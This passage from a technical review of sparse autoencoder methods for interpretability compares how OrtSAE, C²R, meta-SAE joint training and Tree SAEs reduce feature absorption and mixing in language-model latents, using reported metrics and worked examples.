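The decompositions of individual latents also look plausible. One BatchTopK latent fired only on the word "Queen", and its direction was close to the sum of the directions of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. A latent for "jaw" similarly decomposed into latents for "jaw", the mouth, and the token "aw".

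The absorption result is more informative than the composition result. Directions that have little in common are hard for a meta-SAE to compress, so a penalty on overlaps will lower the composition rate whether or not the latents become purer. The claim that OrtSAE finds 9% more distinct features has the same problem. Of the OrtSAE latents, 9% had no BatchTopK latent with a cosine of at least 0.2, while 1.5% of BatchTopK latents had no such match in OrtSAE. But a random direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space would usually count as distinct too, since its highest cosine with 65,536 other random directions is only about 0.1.

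It is not obvious why the penalty reduces absorption so much. In the best-documented case, the latent for "short" had a cosine of just 0.12 (0.014 when squared) with the direction for the letter S. The latent most similar to it is probably one for a related word, and if so, the penalty would not involve the letter latent. The effect may be indirect, for example because latents for different S words lose components they share.

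Penalising overlaps can also make latents less accurate. If a language model represents Einstein and other physicists with similar directions, perfect latents for them would overlap, and the penalty would push the latents away from the true directions. Scores such as the average cosine would improve even though the latents were worse.

*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises the sum of the squared overlaps between all pairs of decoder directions. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between one latent's encoder direction and another's decoder direction, mainly to prevent duplicate latents. The second penalty would not discourage the simple kind of absorption described earlier. In that case, the parent latent's encoder direction is p − δc and the child's decoder direction is c + δp, so their overlap is δ − δ = 0,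 however much of the parent the child has absorbed.

### Consistency across inputs

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, argue that absorption and splitting arise because ordinary sparsity penalties treat each input separately. Nothing in the loss encourages an SAE to represent "starts with S" by the same latent on every word. Their penalty looks at a whole batch of inputs. For each latent i and the latent j with the most similar decoder direction, it is

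ρ² (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

where ρ is the cosine between the two decoder directions, or zero if the cosine is negative. To compute ‖Zᵢ‖, we square the latent's activations on all inputs in the batch, add them up and take the square root.

Suppose a batch contains ten words starting with S, one of which is "short". The table compares an SAE with separate latents to one whose latent for "short" has fully absorbed the letter.

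| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| active latents, over the ten words | 11 | 10 |
| sum of activations (L1) | 11 | 10.41 |
| ‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖ | √10 + 1 = 4.16 | 3 + 1.41 = 4.41 |
| ρ² | 0 | 0.5 |
| ρ² (‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖) | 0 | 2.21 |

Both ordinary measures of sparsity favour absorption, but the new penalty favours separate latents. Jin and colleagues prove that the sum of the two norms rises with absorption once the child latent has taken over more than a threshold share of the parent, which is 25% in this example. Below the threshold, more absorption lowers the sum. The child's share was above the threshold in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they examined in trained SAEs.

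But the norms differ by only 6% between the two columns, so almost all of the penalty comes from ρ². In this example, the method mainly discourages overlapping decoder directions, as OrtSAE does, but gives more weight to latents that fire often and strongly. When Jin and colleagues removed ρ², the penalty also acted on unrelated latents and the reconstruction became much worse.

Each design was trained five times on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 100. The KL score in the table measures how closely the language model's predictions match its original ones when the SAE's reconstructions replace the activations, with 1 meaning no change.

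| SAE | KL score | Average highest cosine | Absorption rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.9621 | 0.333 | 0.191 ± 0.024 |
| Matryoshka | 0.9597 | 0.187 | 0.036 ± 0.007 |
| OrtSAE | 0.9615 | 0.104 | 0.082 ± 0.020 |
| C²R | 0.9628 | 0.099 | 0.066 ± 0.019 |

C²R reduces absorption by about two thirds without damaging the predictions. Its advantage over OrtSAE is uncertain because the intervals overlap, and Matryoshka SAEs still show the least absorption. On Llama-3-8B, C²R lowered absorption from 0.147 to 0.041. On Qwen3-8B, absorption was below 0.01 even for BatchTopK, so there was little to improve.

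The same study found that 4.6% of OrtSAE's latents never fired, compared with 0.9% for C²R and 0.06% for BatchTopK. There is no reason to expect latents that never fire to match any concept, and they could make up a good part of the 9% of OrtSAE latents without a BatchTopK counterpart.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may suppress distinct concepts whose directions are moderately similar. OrtSAE has the same risk, and the absorption rate would not reveal this suppression.

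### Training against a meta-SAE

A penalty on pairs of latents misses directions that overlap only slightly with any single latent but are easy to build from several. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, targets such directions by training a meta-SAE together with the main SAE. The meta-SAE learns to rebuild the main SAE's decoder directions from a few shared components, and the main SAE pays a penalty for each direction that the meta-SAE rebuilds well:

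penalty = λ × average over i of exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

Here d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of dᵢ. With σ² = 1, a direction that the meta-SAE reconstructs perfectly has a penalty of 1 before averaging. For a direction of length one, the penalty is 0.64 if the squared error is 0.45, and 0.37 if the meta-SAE recovers nothing. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE, so the meta-SAE keeps learning new shared components and the main SAE's directions keep moving away from them.

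The main experiment used GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents, 1,800 meta-latents and an L0 of 64. Levinson measured how often latents fire together by the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two latents' on-off patterns. Compared with an ordinary SAE:

- the average absolute phi fell by 7.5%;
- the automated interpretation score rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect;
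- the reconstruction error rose by 9.3%;
- the increase in the language model's prediction loss grew from 2.5% to 3.1%.

The fall in co-occurrence is probably smaller than 7.5%. The ordinary SAE in this comparison had an average phi of 0.00227, but four other ordinary SAEs averaged 0.00215. Compared with those four, the decrease is about 2%. Levinson also chose the best of nine settings mainly by this measure, and selecting a setting that way tends to exaggerate the gain.

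Less co-occurrence does not always mean less mixing. Absorption also lowers phi, because the general latent stops firing when the specific one fires. Levinson did not report an absorption rate.

The case studies are more persuasive. The ordinary SAE had one latent that fired on both senses of "too", while the jointly trained SAE had one latent for excess ("too hot") and another for "also". The jointly trained SAE also separated three uses of "let": making suggestions ("let's go"), moving on to a new topic ("let me now turn to") and giving permission. The imaginary cookie latent used earlier has a real counterpart in Gemma 2 9B, where the ordinary SAE had one latent for both kinds of cookies. The jointly trained SAE had one latent for food and two for web technology.

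Levinson found these cases by searching for ordinary latents that often fire together with several latents in the new SAE. A second ordinary SAE might also have separated some of the senses, since training runs differ, but the case studies do not include this comparison. The separated latents did not always get better descriptions. The original "too" latent scored 0.73, and the new ones scored 0.68 and 0.17. A narrow use of a common word may be harder to describe, so the score could fall even though the latents are purer.

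The method is sensitive to the penalty's strength. At λ = 1, co-occurrence increased and the reconstruction error rose by 13 to 20%. Levinson suggests that a strong penalty separates directions that belong close together. A weaker penalty lowered phi by 3.5% and raised the error by only 1.8%. On Gemma 2 9B, the setting that worked best on GPT-2 raised the interpretation score by 8.6%, but the results for this model are tentative because training had not finished.

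### Explicit trees of latents

Matryoshka SAEs encourage general latents to stay active but do not specify which latent is the parent of which. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns most latents a parent and lets a latent fire only when its parent fires. It combines this rule with a nested loss like the one in Matryoshka SAEs. During training, it periodically moves latents that have stopped firing to parents that need more children.

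The rule prevents complete absorption between a latent and its assigned parent. If the latent for "short" is a child of the latent for "starts with S", it cannot fire unless the parent fires. The parent could still fire very weakly, with the child supplying most of the "starts with S" direction, but the nested loss discourages this.

On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs performed about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting and slightly worse on composition. They also reconstructed the activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. The main drawback was that they had more latents that never fire. The evidence for larger models is limited.

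A tree can also introduce mixing if training assigns a latent to the wrong parent, because the parent then has to fire on unrelated inputs for the child to fire at all. One latent in a Tree SAE responded mainly to words for times, such as "today" and "morning", but it also fired weakly wherever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. Cao and colleagues use this example to show that latents that fire together are not necessarily parent and child. They propose a further test that both latents' decoder directions must match the direction of the child concept. Tree SAEs passed this test more often than other designs, though some of their pairs still failed it.

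The reweighted loss by Cui and colleagues changes the ordinary error differently, by giving some activation dimensions more weight than others. Their theory suggests that suitable weights bring the best SAE closer to the true concepts when those concepts are not extremely sparse. None of the comparisons above includes this method, so its effect on absorption or hedging is unclear.

### Training data or training method

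Researchers disagree about what causes mixing. Mencattini and colleagues hold that only different training data can reduce it without raising L0 or the reconstruction error. Bussmann and colleagues blame "myopic training objectives", which simple changes to training can correct. Sun and colleagues, who replaced the SAE's encoder with a search, blame the architecture.

Matryoshka SAEs and joint training with a meta-SAE are consistent with the work of Mencattini and colleagues, because both methods increase the reconstruction error. At least for Matryoshka SAEs, a modest increase can bring a large reduction in absorption.

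C²R's results are harder to reconcile with the theorem, since absorption fell by two thirds while L0 stayed the same and the language model's predictions were no worse. But the KL score measures predictions, while the theorem concerns squared error. The theorem also applies only to optimal SAEs, and an ordinary trained SAE may be far from optimal. If C²R really doesn't increase squared error, the most likely explanation is that BatchTopK training had left room for improvement. In that case, changing the training method can reduce mixing without increasing the error until the SAE reaches the optimum.

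Jin and colleagues also varied the training data. The absorption rate of BatchTopK SAEs was 0.19 with 500 million tokens of web text, 0.21 with a billion, and 0.19 with a more varied collection of texts. Changing the method had a much larger effect than changing the data. These results only weakly test the claim by Mencattini and colleagues, because the data changes were not meant to alter which concepts occur together.

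For some concepts, such a change should work. In the earlier example of ships and the sea, doubling the number of texts about the sea without ships would make the joint latent increase the error. In an SAE with a decoder bias, hedging between the two concepts would disappear once they were independent. However, researchers would have to know the concepts in advance to balance the data this way.

Choosing different texts would not be enough to separate a parent concept from its child, because "short" starts with S in every text. Making the word rarer would only reduce the benefit of mixing the two. To remove this kind of mixing, the training method has to eliminate its net benefit, as the nested loss does for absorption.

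In *SynthSAEBench*, supervised probes with the same form as the encoder detected the concepts almost perfectly, and many of those concepts have parents or children. The encoder's form is therefore probably not the main obstacle to separating parent and child concepts.
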